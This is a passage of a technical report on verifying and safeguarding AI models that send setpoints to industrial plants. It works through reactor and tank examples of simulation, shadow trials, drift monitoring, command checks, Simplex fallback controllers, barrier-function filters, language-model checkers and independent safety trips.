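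For the reactor, the greater difficulty is knowing whether the simulator behaves like the plant. The simple process model could not account for the trip because it leaves out the heat of the reaction. A simulator built on it could run for 3 million hours without overheating. The rule of three would then give a low upper bound on the rate of overheating, but that bound would not apply to the real reactor. A digital twin that engineers keep adjusting to live readings should match normal operation better, but those readings contain little about abnormal operation.

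Simulators are better at finding failures than at showing that failures are rare. In a simulator, engineers can combine a reactive raw material, warm cooling water and a stuck thermometer without waiting for all three to occur together in the plant. If the model responds with an unsafe temperature of 88 °C, they have found a fault to fix, even if they cannot say how often the combination will occur.

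In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real local controller, gateway and command check to a simulated reactor. They can cut the connection mid-batch, deliver commands five minutes late or send a reading in the wrong units. Such a test would catch many timing and switching faults that a pure simulation leaves out, such as a fallback controller that repeatedly switches on and off. Because the chemistry is still simulated, the test provides no new evidence about how a real batch reacts.

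General benchmarks are even less representative of conditions at any one plant. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, with help from a language model whose ratings were checked against experts'. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. These models control robots rather than industrial processes, but a gap between benchmark success and industrial readiness is likely for both.

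### Trials on the real plant

Engineers can also connect the model to live data and record its setpoints without sending them to the reactor, which is often called shadow mode. This exposes the model to real sensors, network delays and raw materials at almost no risk. Engineers can then measure how often setpoints arrive late and how often they fall outside 70 to 90 °C, and see where they differ from the operators' choices.

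If the operators held 82 °C when the model's setpoint was 86 °C, the plant has no record of what would have happened at 86 °C. Self-driving cars pose the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026) observe that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that it needed to brake. Assessors have to use a simulator to reconstruct the other outcome from the logs, so the trial's result still depends on the simulator they choose.

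Shadow mode also misses faults that arise only from feedback. The controller that caused growing temperature swings in the reactor when its readings were five minutes old would look harmless, because the existing controller would hold the temperature near 80 °C and the tested one would output setpoints close to 80 °C.

A limited trial, in which the model controls the plant for a short time or within a narrow range, does test the feedback. It provides the best available evidence of ordinary performance, as the alternating days in the two commercial buildings did for energy use. But it is too short to rule out rare dangers. Even if nothing dangerous happened during the 35-day run at the ENEOS column, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one dangerous failure every 12 days. The run also took place in January and February, so it did not test the model in summer.

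Testing can also miss a dangerous reading if it measures only the average error. ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2020), a standard for verifying and validating advanced process control, sets checkpoints from the requirements stage to support after installation. Its example of a quantitative indicator is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between target and measurement. If 10,000 readings are each 0.5 °C from the target, the mean squared error is 0.25. If one of them is instead 25 °C too high, the error rises only to 0.31, although a reactor with a target of 85 °C would have reached its trip point. Engineers need the average to judge product quality, but they should report the worst readings next to it.

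### Proofs about neural networks

In formal verification, a tool takes the network's weights and tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, not just for a tested sample.

A toy network shows how this works. It reads the cooling water temperature x and calculates

setpoint = 84 − 3 × max(0, x − 19) + 2 × max(0, x − 20).

The engineers want a proof that the setpoint never exceeds 85 °C while the water is between 18 and 22 °C. A fast method bounds each part separately. The first max term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so the setpoint cannot exceed 84 − 0 + 4 = 88 °C. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it combines the smallest value of the first term with the largest value of the second, which no single temperature produces. The tool then splits the range at 20 °C and recalculates the bound for each half. Below 20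 °C the bound is 84 °C, and above it the bound is 84 − 3 + 4 = 85 °C, which completes the proof.

Each max term is a neuron that is either off or on. Two neurons have up to four combinations of states, and 300 have up to about 2 × 10^90. Tools avoid examining most of these combinations, but the work can still grow steeply with the number of neurons, the number of inputs that vary and the width of their ranges. A proof may therefore be feasible for a large network when one reading varies slightly, but not for a much smaller network when 300 readings vary across their full ranges. In *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025), Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues judge that formal verification and worst-case guarantees are not broadly applicable to typical industrial AI, and recommend realistic stress tests instead.

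Where a proof is feasible, its usefulness depends on the property proved. Proving that the output stays between 70 and 90 °C adds little when a few lines of on-site code can enforce the same limits. Proving that a more reactive raw material never leads to a higher setpoint, or that an error of half a degree in one thermometer never moves the setpoint by more than 2 °C, would be more useful. A proof about the network alone cannot show that 84 °C is safe for the reactor, because that also requires a model of the reactor. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software proofs, which apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings rather than to the product in the real world. The proof also covers only one set of weights, so the vendor has to repeat it after retraining.

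### When the plant changes after the test

A model that passed every test can become unsuitable because the plant has changed. For example, deposits build up on a heat exchanger, a sensor ages, or the plant buys from a new supplier. This growing mismatch between a model and its process is called drift.

Engineers can look for drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data, which would reveal an unfamiliar raw material. They can also compare the model's predictions with what happens next, which would reveal that the plant responds differently to familiar inputs. For example, five minutes after the setpoint changes from 82 to 86 °C, the reactor should reach 83.6 °C, which is 40% of the way to the new setpoint. If deposits have slowed it to 30%, it will reach only 83.2 °C. If random error in each comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, engineers need about 14 such changes before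 the average difference of 0.4 °C stands out clearly, which takes a week at two changes a day.

The local controller can hide the problem for longer. As deposits reduce the cooling, the controller opens the coolant valve further, which keeps the temperature on target. Monitoring the valve position would give months more warning than monitoring only the temperature, which may not change until the valve is fully open and the reactor has no spare cooling for a fast reaction.

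A sudden change leaves no such time. On the night of the trip, 30 minutes passed between the bad setpoint and the shutdown. A monitor that compares one day's data with the previous day's would not have detected the new material until the next morning, and would have missed it if its input was the old laboratory analysis. A more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms. If it checked each of 300 inputs every five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand checks, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day.

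Windmann and colleagues designed their card to make this monitoring routine. It records the model's version, intended use, data and known limits, and defines the operating conditions in which the model should perform well. Engineers then test for drift, check whether the model's uncertainty estimates are realistic, and simulate increasingly severe sensor faults to see how quickly performance declines. They split training and test data by date, because a random split would let the model train on readings taken minutes after the ones it has to predict.

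The team tried the card on a model that estimates the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation. Most of the effort went into organising the data and test scenarios; software could then generate the card fairly easily. However, the model did not control the process, and the trial did not establish how early the card would reveal drift in a real plant. Windmann and colleagues also state that the card covers the model rather than the complete system, and is not sufficient on its own for high-risk uses.

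### What a plant could claim

After a year of such work, the reactor's owner might be able to defend the claim that "Version 7, with raw materials from these three suppliers and cooling water between 10 and 24 °C, gave acceptable product in at least 98% of batches." The claim is limited to the version and conditions that the tests sampled, so the owner knows it does not cover material from a fourth supplier.

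If the owner claims that version 7 will cause dangerous overheating less than once in a million hours, a year without overheating at one plant is not enough evidence. It supports only a claim of less than about once in four months. The owner would have to support the rest with something other than the model's record, such as equipment that keeps the reactor safe when the model is wrong and that is simple enough for engineers to analyse and test separately.

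## Can the AI's commands be kept within safe limits?

A local command check, which is a program that runs on site, can be far simpler than the remote model whose commands it tests. If the check guarantees that every command it accepts is safe, the plant does not need to understand the model. The example reactor would stay below 110 °C even if the vendor retrained the model overnight or an intruder took it over.

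The guarantee depends on four premises:

1. The engineers know the safe region, which is the set of conditions from which the plant can still stay out of danger.
2. The sensors show the plant's real condition.
3. The check works, so it accepts a command only if the plant will stay in the safe region at least until the next check.
4. Whenever the check rejects a command, a safe alternative exists.

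If the plant starts in the safe region and all four premises hold, it will still be there at the next check and, by the same reasoning, at every later one, regardless of how the model generates its commands. The guarantee covers only safety, so the model could still ruin every batch with safe setpoints.

### Range and rate limits

The simplest check compares each command with fixed limits, such as 70 and 90 °C for the reactor's setpoint. It needs no sensor readings, and engineers can test it in an afternoon. But in a real process, the safe range for one setting usually depends on other conditions. On the night of the trip, the check allowed a setpoint of 88 °C, which is safe for most raw materials but was too hot for the one in use. An upper limit of 80 °C might have prevented the trip, but it would also have blocked the reactor's usual setpoint of 82 °C.

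A rate limit restricts how quickly a command can change. If the setpoint may move by only 2 °C every five minutes, a request at 02:10 to go from 82 to 88 °C takes full effect at 02:20. The reactor warms more slowly, so an operator has longer to notice. But an urgent cut from 88 to 76 °C would take 25 minutes under the same limit. The plant could allow faster cuts than increases, although a sudden cut can leave unreacted material in the vessel. A rate limit also doesn't stop a model from moving the setpoint steadily in the wrong direction, because small steps still eventually reach 90 °C.

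### Two acceptable commands that are dangerous together

Suppose the energy-saving optimiser from the earlier example can set the cooling water anywhere between 10 and 24 °C. With a typical raw material, the reaction gives off 200 kW of heat at 82 °C and 300 kW at 88 °C. The cooling system can remove 4.5 kW for every degree that the reactor is hotter than the water.

| Reactor temperature | Heat from the reaction | Maximum cooling, water at 10 °C | Maximum cooling, water at 24 °C |
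|---|---|---|---|
| 82 °C | 200 kW | 324 kW | 261 kW |
| 88 °C | 300 kW | 351 kW | 288 kW |

Raising the reactor to 88 °C is safe while the cooling water is at 10 °C, and warming the water to 24 °C is safe while the reactor is at 82 °C. Together, the two commands leave the cooling 12 kW short, and the reactor keeps heating up. Both commands are within their permitted ranges, so separate range checks would pass them.

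A better check would calculate the heat and the cooling together and require, for example, 10% more cooling than heat. It would then reject whichever of the two requests came second. It would also have to consider settings it had already accepted, because the water takes time to warm up and its current temperature may still look safe. And it would have to process requests one at a time, because if both arrived at once and it compared each with the old settings, both would pass.

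### NAMUR's Verification of Request

NAMUR's recommendation NE 178, Verification of Request, sets out a sequence of steps for checking both the command and the plant's condition. The table applies these steps to Pakala and Diedrich's test case, a water tank, and to a request to set the reactor to 88 °C.

| Step | What the software does | Water tank | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Confirms who sent the request and what that sender may do | Checks the sender's certificate | Allows the reactor's model to change this setpoint |
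| Verification | Tests the request against the plant owner's yes-or-no conditions | Allows only two requests, to open or to close the inlet | Rejects a request that contains no temperature |
| Mapping | Translates the request into a change to a device | "Close the inlet" becomes a new position for valve 0041 | "88 °C" becomes a new value in the local controller |
| Acceptance | Checks whether the plant is ready for a change | Accepts, since no staff need to be present | Rejects the request during an alarm |
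| Mapping verification | Checks whether this specific change is needed and allowed | Reads the water level | Compares heat with cooling |
| Execution | Makes the change | Closes the inlet and then the outlet | Writes 88 °C |
| Feedback and logging | Reports the result and stores a time-stamped record of each step | Reports that it has made the change | Reports which value it wrote |

The tank's inlet may close only when the level is above the midpoint between the two thresholds, because the supply might never come back on. With thresholds of 1 and 3 m, the midpoint is 2 m, so the software would allow a request to close the inlet at 2.4 m and reject it at 1.6 m.

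The prototype has weaker checks at the execution step. It reports success without confirming that both valves have moved, so it would report success even if one were stuck. Reading each valve's position afterwards would reveal the fault.

Feedback also matters for retraining the model. If the software reduced a setpoint from 88 °C to 84 °C without reporting the change, the reactor would warm less than the model predicted. If the vendor later retrained the model on those records, the model would learn that a setpoint of 88 °C has a weaker effect than it really does. Valve World Expo notes that the feedback in NE 178 gives the sender the status of a request without revealing internal details of the plant. Even so, the value actually written seems worth disclosing.

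*An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (Zhao, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller implementation that runs all the steps on one industrial computer at the site. It also includes a queue, which the water-tank prototype lacks. The queue stores approved requests by priority, keeps them through a power cut and releases each one only after the previous one has finished. This would prevent the problem of two requests passing at once, provided the software rereads the plant's settings for each request.

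The team tested the system with one valid request, to run a stirrer at 700 revolutions per minute, and seven invalid ones. The system carried out the valid request and rejected the others with an explanation. The test shows that each step can work, but people triggered the requests by hand in a laboratory, with no cloud connection.

The sample rules are also simple. The last step compares each value with its own limit, such as 2,000 revolutions per minute for the stirrer, so it would miss the dangerous combination of reactor and water temperatures. The acceptance rule requires the equipment to be idle. That suits a change of recipe, but a reactor that receives a setpoint every five minutes is never idle during a batch.

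NE 178 does not specify how to implement each step. Zhao and colleagues say that industry has not yet fully put it into practice, though they mention proprietary products from ABB and Emerson. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Call for Experts* (2025) sought members for a new working group to develop practical solutions. A plant that adopts NE 178 therefore gets a sound sequence of steps, but its engineers still have to know the safe region and write the rules.

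### Switching to a simpler controller

Another approach is to let the AI run the process until the plant gets close to danger, and then switch to a simpler controller. Lui Sha proposed this in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes this design, called the Simplex architecture, as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The Boeing 777 similarly has a sophisticated primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

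Simplex has three parts: an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance. They do not have to certify the advanced controller, so the design suits machine learning. In this report, the remote model is the advanced controller and the fallback controller is the baseline controller.

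The switching rule depends on what the fallback can still rescue. Waiting until the reactor reaches a dangerous temperature would be too late, because cooling takes time to work. The decision module has to switch while the fallback can still keep the reactor safe, which gives

switching temperature = highest recoverable temperature − fastest warming rate × (time between checks + response time).

Suppose full cooling can stop the unusually reactive batch from overheating only if the cooling starts at 86 °C or below. The reactor warms by at most 0.5 °C a minute up to that point, the module checks every minute, and the cooling takes two minutes to respond. The module then has to switch to full cooling at 86 − 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 84.5 °C. On the night of the trip, the reactor warmed from 82 to 87 °C in ten minutes, so the module would have switched at about 02:15, ten minutes before the coolant valve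 was fully open. If the module checked only every five minutes, it would have to switch at 82.5 °C, barely above the normal setpoint.

But setting the right limit would require knowing which raw material was in the reactor, because a reaction with a milder one might be recoverable from 95 °C. A module that relied on that night's out-of-date laboratory analysis would have had the wrong limit. A simple rule could have prevented this by applying the strictest limit whenever the batch number on the analysis did not match the batch in the reactor.

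The safe region can also shrink as equipment wears. To handle physical faults, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) propose RSimplex, a version that switches to the fallback when the plant leaves its permitted region, as usual, but also in response to a monitor of the uncertainty in the system. In the reactor, such a monitor might detect that opening the coolant valve lowers the temperature less than it should. The fallback could then take over before the temperature itself looked dangerous.

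Opinions differ on how thoroughly engineers must verify the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of these methods, describes one school of thought that puts a heavy burden of proof on the fallback, the monitor and the decision logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the fallback. The fallback can be as simple as a fixed manoeuvre, such as the roll and pull-up in one aircraft system that the survey describes.

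*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In its case studies, groups of robots and F-16 aircraft provably avoid collisions even though their neural networks sometimes output unsafe commands. For the reactor, the same idea could mean testing an escape plan before accepting each setpoint. If a process model shows that the plan would still bring the reactor to a safe state, the software accepts the setpoint and stores the plan. If no new plan passes, the software rejects the setpoint and carries out the last stored plan. The process model then becomes the part that engineers have to verify.

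All these designs have to act before the plant runs out of safe alternatives. By 02:25 on the night of the trip, the coolant valve was fully open, so no setpoint between 70 and 90 °C could have cooled the reactor any faster. A check that started then could have rejected every command from the model and still not prevented the trip.

### Trimming a command instead of rejecting it

A safety filter based on a control barrier function changes an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. The barrier function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how fast its value can fall.

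Take a tank with a floor area of 10 m² and a maximum level of 4 m. The barrier function h is the remaining height, so h = 4 − level. The filter requires h to shrink by no more than 10% of its current value per minute:

dh/dt ≥ −0.1 × h.

If q is the net inflow, meaning the flow in minus the flow out, the remaining height shrinks by q/10 metres per minute. The condition therefore becomes

q ≤ 10 × 0.1 × h.

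At 3.5 m, the remaining height is 0.5 m, so the limit is 0.5 m³/min. If the remote model's command is 0.8 m³/min, the filter cuts it to 0.5 m³/min. At 3 m, the limit is 1 m³/min, so the filter passes the same command unchanged. At 4 m, the limit is zero.

Each minute, the level can rise by only a fraction of the remaining height, so it can get ever closer to 4 m but never exceed it. The 0.1 is a design choice. A larger value would let the tank fill faster near the top but leave less time for the valve to respond. When there are several commands, the filter searches for the permitted combination closest to the one requested.

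A safe alternative is easy to find for the tank, because closing the inlet always stops the level from rising. A barrier function for the reactor would have to account for the unreacted material and the available cooling as well as the temperature. Finding one is much harder, and for some conditions there may be no command that satisfies it.

### When an update goes missing

The filter has to run on site. Suppose the remote model plans to fill the tank from 3.5 m at 0.8 m³/min for five minutes and then close the inlet. The plan is safe because the level would stop at 3.9 m, but the connection fails and the command to close the inlet never arrives. The table shows what happens with no filter, with a cloud filter that trims the first command before the connection fails, and with an on-site filter that recalculates the limit every minute.

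| Minutes from the first command | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with no filter (m) | 3.50 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| Level with a filter in the cloud (m) | 3.50 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Level with an on-site filter (m) | 3.50 | 3.70 | 3.83 | 3.90 |

Without a filter, the tank passes its limit after six and a quarter minutes. The filter in the cloud only delays this until the tenth minute, because an inflow of 0.5 m³/min is safe at 3.5 m but not at 3.9 m. The on-site filter keeps reducing the inflow as the tank fills, so the old command cannot cause an overflow no matter how long the connection is down.

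Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection to an earlier design that put Verification of Request on Microsoft's cloud. They argue that hosting the check there exposes it to cyber attacks and gives the plant limited control over it.

### When the measurements are wrong

Even an on-site filter relies on its instruments. The tank's filter limits the net inflow, so it depends on the outflow meter. If that meter reads 0.3 m³/min too high, the filter lets in 0.3 m³/min too much. If the tank started at 3.5 m and the model kept sending commands for more water, the level would pass 4 m in less than ten minutes and approach 4.3 m. If the level gauge also read 0.2 m too low, the level would approach 4.5 m.

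Engineers can allow for errors of a known size by giving the filter a lower limit, here 3.5 m instead of 4 m. This does not help if the gauge sticks, because the filter then allows the same inflow indefinitely. A second gauge would give a different reading, and the filter could then close the inlet until someone had found the fault.

Old readings cause similar errors, so the check should come as late as possible, ideally in the same step that writes the command.

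### Can a language model do the checking?

A plant might use a language model to judge commands, because it can read requests in ordinary language. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tests whether such a model gets enough information to judge them. The paper cites a 2025 project in which a language model changes settings on a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the model and the controller.

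The test has 15 pairs of cases, drawn from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair have the same command, but the machine's state makes it safe in one and unsafe in the other. For example, "Open inlet valve for filling" is acceptable when a tank is 50% full but not when it is 96% full. A model scores a point only if it judges both cases correctly. Four models judged the pairs from the text of the command alone, then with the safety rules added, and finally with the machine's state as well.

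| Model | Correct pairs, text only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Without the machine state, the two cases in a pair look identical to the model, so it cannot reliably give different answers. The three correct pairs in the first two columns came from random variation between runs. Ordinary accuracy hides this failure to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Given only the text of 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe, one model allowed every command and scored 34%, while another denied every command and scored 66%.

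This result applies to any model, however capable, because it concerns missing information. The scores with machine state are less general because all four models are small, the test has only 15 pairs, and Taukoor and colleagues wrote most of the rules. They also supplied complete and current readings, which a plant cannot always do, and did not run any of the commands on real or simulated equipment.

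An ordinary program that applied the rules to the machine state got all 15 pairs right. This is unsurprising because the same rules defined the correct answers, and Taukoor and colleagues state that the result is not independent evidence of safety. It does suggest that a language model adds little to the final decision once engineers have written down the rules. The model could still translate an operator's request into a specific command for the program to check.

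Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, also leave the decision to ordinary rules. Their framework evaluates advice from language models before a plant uses it, and does not screen commands during operation. The model's advice goes into a structured record, which has to pass five tests:

- The record is complete and valid.
- The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
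- The model has understood the hazard well enough to justify the action, or has referred the decision to someone else.
- The model has the authority to propose this action, and the action follows the plant's procedures.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable over a fixed period, which the model cannot shorten to leave out delayed effects.

Advice that fails any one test gets no overall score. This is sensible, because under the framework's weights, advice with disastrous physical consequences would still average 0.70 out of 1 if it were perfect in every other respect. When the evidence is poor, advice to wait, check a reading or call someone can pass, so a model can do well without proposing a change.

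The first release of *ADMITBench* covers a cooled reactor and a distillation column. In one of the column's cases, the model lacks the authority to act and must refer the decision upwards. Misra and colleagues propose the test but do not report how any language model performed on it. The test's verdicts depend on a description of the plant that engineers have to write and review. If that description gave the wrong cooling capacity for the reactor, the software would give the same wrong verdict every time.

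### What a command check costs

A check makes the AI less useful whenever it blocks or trims a good command. Google accepted this tradeoff when it kept its cooling AI within a narrow operating range, even though the AI's commands already had to pass two checks. The plan to fill the tank to 3.9 m was safe as long as the connection worked, but the tank's filter makes it take just over fifteen minutes instead of five. Lowering the limit to 3.5 m to allow for instrument errors also leaves 5 m³ of storage unused.

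If the check wrongly rejects 1% of the reactor's 288 daily setpoints, and each rejection puts the fallback controller in charge for half an hour, the fallback controller will run the reactor about 6% of the time. If one command in 10,000 is truly dangerous, the staff will see about 100 false rejections for every correct one. They may then widen the limits to reduce the interruptions, which makes the check less likely to stop a dangerous command.

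A badly chosen checker can block harmless commands much more often. Given only the text, Mistral Small 24B denied all 49 commands that Taukoor and colleagues had labelled harmless under normal conditions. After it received the rules, it still denied 18. Granite Guardian 3 and Llama-Guard 3, two models designed to flag harmful text, were also tested. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 26 of the 49 harmless commands. Llama-Guard 3 flagged only two, but it also missed all 28 commands in a group whose safety depended on the state of the machine.

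Engineers also need to validate the check, which is easier because it is simple. For a given raw material, the rule that compares heat with cooling depends on only two temperatures, so they can test all 315 combinations of whole degrees within the permitted ranges, which would be impossible for a model with 300 inputs. They should take the expected answers from measurements or a separate calculation, because a test based on the check's own rules would repeat any mistakes in them. CrowdStrike's validator missed the faulty update for a similar reason.

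Engineers also have to keep validating the check once it is in use. If deposits reduce the cooling from 4.5 to 3.8 kW per degree, the system can remove only 296 kW with the reactor at 88 °C and the water at 10 °C, while the reaction still gives off 300 kW. A check that still used the old figure would accept those temperatures. Engineers therefore need to measure the cooling capacity regularly and tighten the rule as the capacity falls. They also need an independent trip with its own thermometer, because one faulty sensor could give both the model and the check a wrong reading.

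## How far can a separate safety system be relied on?

The example reactor's independent trip shuts it down at 110 °C, whatever the remote model, the command check and the local controller are doing. AI control still needs safety assurance, because the trip can fail, and a model that pushes the reactor towards 110 °C more often gives it more chances to do so. People sometimes argue that the trip makes this assurance unnecessary. The argument has some force, since the trip works without any knowledge of the model, but it assumes that the trip will always work.

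### What a trip does

Plants keep the safety system separate from the control system because the control system can itself cause the danger. If one computer both heated a reactor and shut it down when it got too hot, a single fault could overheat the reactor and prevent the shutdown.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when the process reaches a dangerous limit. ISA (2024), a professional society for automation engineers, divides it into input elements, a logic solver and final elements. In the reactor, these are thermometers, a safety controller that compares their readings with 110 °C, and valves that shut off the raw material and start the emergency cooling. A demand is an event in which the system has to act.

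Because the trip is idle between demands, it can fail without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore estimate its probability of failure on demand, and IEC 61508 sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives these ranges for functions that rarely have to act:

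| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Failures, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

For functions that act often, or that run continuously as part of normal operation, the standard uses the frequency of dangerous failures instead:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
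|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A SIL applies to one function, such as the trip at 110 °C, and sets design rules as well as a numerical target. The first edition of IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 for the process industry, normally required a SIL 2 function to keep working after any one of its sensors failed (IEC, 2003). A second edition replaced that text in 2016.

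### More demands on the same trip

Lundteigen calculates how often a trip fails to prevent a hazardous event as

hazard frequency = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the reactor's trip has a 0.005 probability of failing on demand, which is within SIL 2, and there are 0.1 demands a year. The reactor exceeds its limit without a shutdown 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. Now suppose the remote model starts running batches hotter because they finish sooner, and demands rise to one a year. The reactor now exceeds its limit without a shutdown once in 200 years, even though the trip is unchanged and still SIL 2.

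A fairly small change in operation can cause such a rise. Suppose the reactor runs one batch a day, and the batches' peak temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 °C. An average peak of 89 °C leads to about one demand in ten years, and an average of 93 °C to about one a year. Real peaks may not follow a bell curve this far from the average, but demands will usually rise much faster than the temperature.

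If the plant's target is at most one such event in 1,000 years, the original reactor meets it and the optimised one does not. At one demand a year, the trip would need a probability of failure of 0.001 to meet the target. This is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, where Lundteigen chooses the stricter grade. With a target of once in 10,000 years, the same reasoning leads to SIL 4. IEC describes single SIL 4 functions as rare in the process industry and tells plants to avoid them where reasonably practicable, so a plant cannot always compensate for more frequent demands with a more reliable trip.

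The engineers should be able to notice the problem from the trip's specification, which IEC requires to state the assumed sources and rate of demands, but they may not check it. Lundteigen explains that plants review changes to a safety system, sometimes going back to the original hazard assessment. An update to the optimiser does not change the safety system, so it could make the assumed rate wrong without triggering that review.

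The change will also be slow to show up in the trip's record. At an average of one demand a year, there is a 37% chance of no demands in the first year. Counting batches that pass 100 °C would give an earlier warning.

IEC 61511 also limits how low a demand rate engineers may assume. They may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

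A provider that serves many plants will also see events more often than any single plant does. Across fifty such reactors, a rate of one event per reactor every 2,000 years works out to one every 40 years on average, and a rate of one every 200 years works out to one every four years.

### Where the formula stops working

Multiplying the number of demands by the probability of failure works well only when demands are much rarer than tests of the trip. Suppose the trip develops a hidden failure once in 100 years on average, and staff test it once a year. Each failure stays hidden for about six months, so the trip is out of action for about half a year in every 100, which gives the 0.005 probability of failure.

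Once the trip has failed, the next demand causes the accident, unless a test finds the failure first. Let λ be the number of hidden failures per year, d the number of demands per year and T the years between tests. If demands arrive at random and staff repair every failure they find, then

hazard frequency = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) ÷ (dT)].

The part in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives before the next test. With λ = 0.01 and T = 1, the two formulas compare as follows:

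| Demands per year | Average time between events, simple formula | With the timing of tests included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 years | 2,070 years |
| 1 | 200 years | 270 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 111 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 101 years |

The simple formula is nearly right at 0.1 demands a year, a little pessimistic at one and much too pessimistic at ten, because accidents cannot happen more often than the trip fails, which is once a century. Engineers therefore use the second SIL table for frequent demands. One failure in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1 in that table, although the same equipment can be SIL 2 when it rarely has to act.

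At one demand a year, the optimised reactor is exactly on the boundary between low and high demand. Lundteigen counts that rate as high demand, while Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* (2017) puts the boundary just above it. A plant this close to the boundary should do both the low-demand and high-demand calculations.

If the reactor would overheat whenever the model stopped correcting it, the model would be preventing the danger continuously, not just placing an occasional demand on the safety system. Lundteigen treats control functions as part of functional safety when safety depends on their continuous operation, as in railway signalling. The plant's operator would then have to assure the model as a safety function or, more realistically, redesign the process so that a local controller could keep it stable alone.

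The formula also depends on a working trip acting fast enough. Suppose the vessel is safe up to 120 °C, and the trip starts emergency cooling at 110 °C, which takes two minutes to stop the temperature rising. If the reactor is warming by 3 °C a minute, it peaks at about 116 °C. If the model has set conditions that warm it by 8 °C a minute, it reaches 126 °C even though every part of the trip works. IEC requires the specification to include the response time, but the figure is valid only for the warming rates the engineers considered.

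Several successful trips can also create a new hazard together. IEC gives the example of many vessels releasing gas into one flare system, which burns it off. If one faulty update trips four reactors at once, each might shut down correctly, but their combined gas might still overload the shared flare.

### Is the trip independent?

The calculations so far assume that whatever causes a demand has no effect on the trip. If instead one demand in 50 has a cause that also disables the trip, the probability of failure on demand rises from 0.005 to about 0.025. At one demand a year, the simple formula then gives one event every 40 years instead of one every 200.

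A thermometer shared by both controllers is the clearest example. If it sticks at 82 °C, as described earlier, the local controller overheats the reactor, and the safety controller does nothing because it also receives 82 °C. If this fault occurs once in 100 years and nobody notices it in time, it alone causes overheating 20 times as often as originally calculated.

| What the two systems share | How one fault can cause a demand and block the trip | Possible remedy |
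|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | It sticks at a low reading | Separate thermometers for the trip |
| Coolant valve | It jams almost closed, and the trip cannot open it | A second valve for the trip |
| Network | Heavy traffic delays both control commands and trip signals | Direct wiring for the trip |
| Power supply | An outage stops both the coolant pump and the safety controller | Backup power, and valves that move to a safe position without power |
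| Engineering access | Someone with one password alters both programs | Separate accounts and a physical lock on the safety controller |

IEC allows the two systems to exchange operating information if this does not compromise safety, so the remote model could receive a copy of the trip's temperature readings. But if a device's failure would itself cause a demand on the safety system, the plant may share it between the systems only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. IEC also asks plants to assess whether the layers of protection use different technology and are physically separate. Layers can fail together even if no wire connects them, for example when the same deposits block both a sensor and a relief valve.

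An optimiser may also be able to influence the trip limit. Suppose the safety controller trips at 110 °C for reactive recipes and 125 °C for mild ones, and looks up the current recipe in a database that the remote model can edit. If the database wrongly showed a mild recipe during a reactive batch, the controller would not trip until 125 °C. The trip would depend on the AI even though it had its own thermometer, wiring and valves. It is safer to have staff select the recipe on the safety controller itself, or to use 110 °C for every batch. Engineers should also check that no outside software can switch on a bypass, the setting that disables a trip during maintenance or start-up.

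### Hazards without a trip

Engineers design each safety function for a specific hazardous event, so a high-temperature trip does not protect against every result of a bad setpoint.

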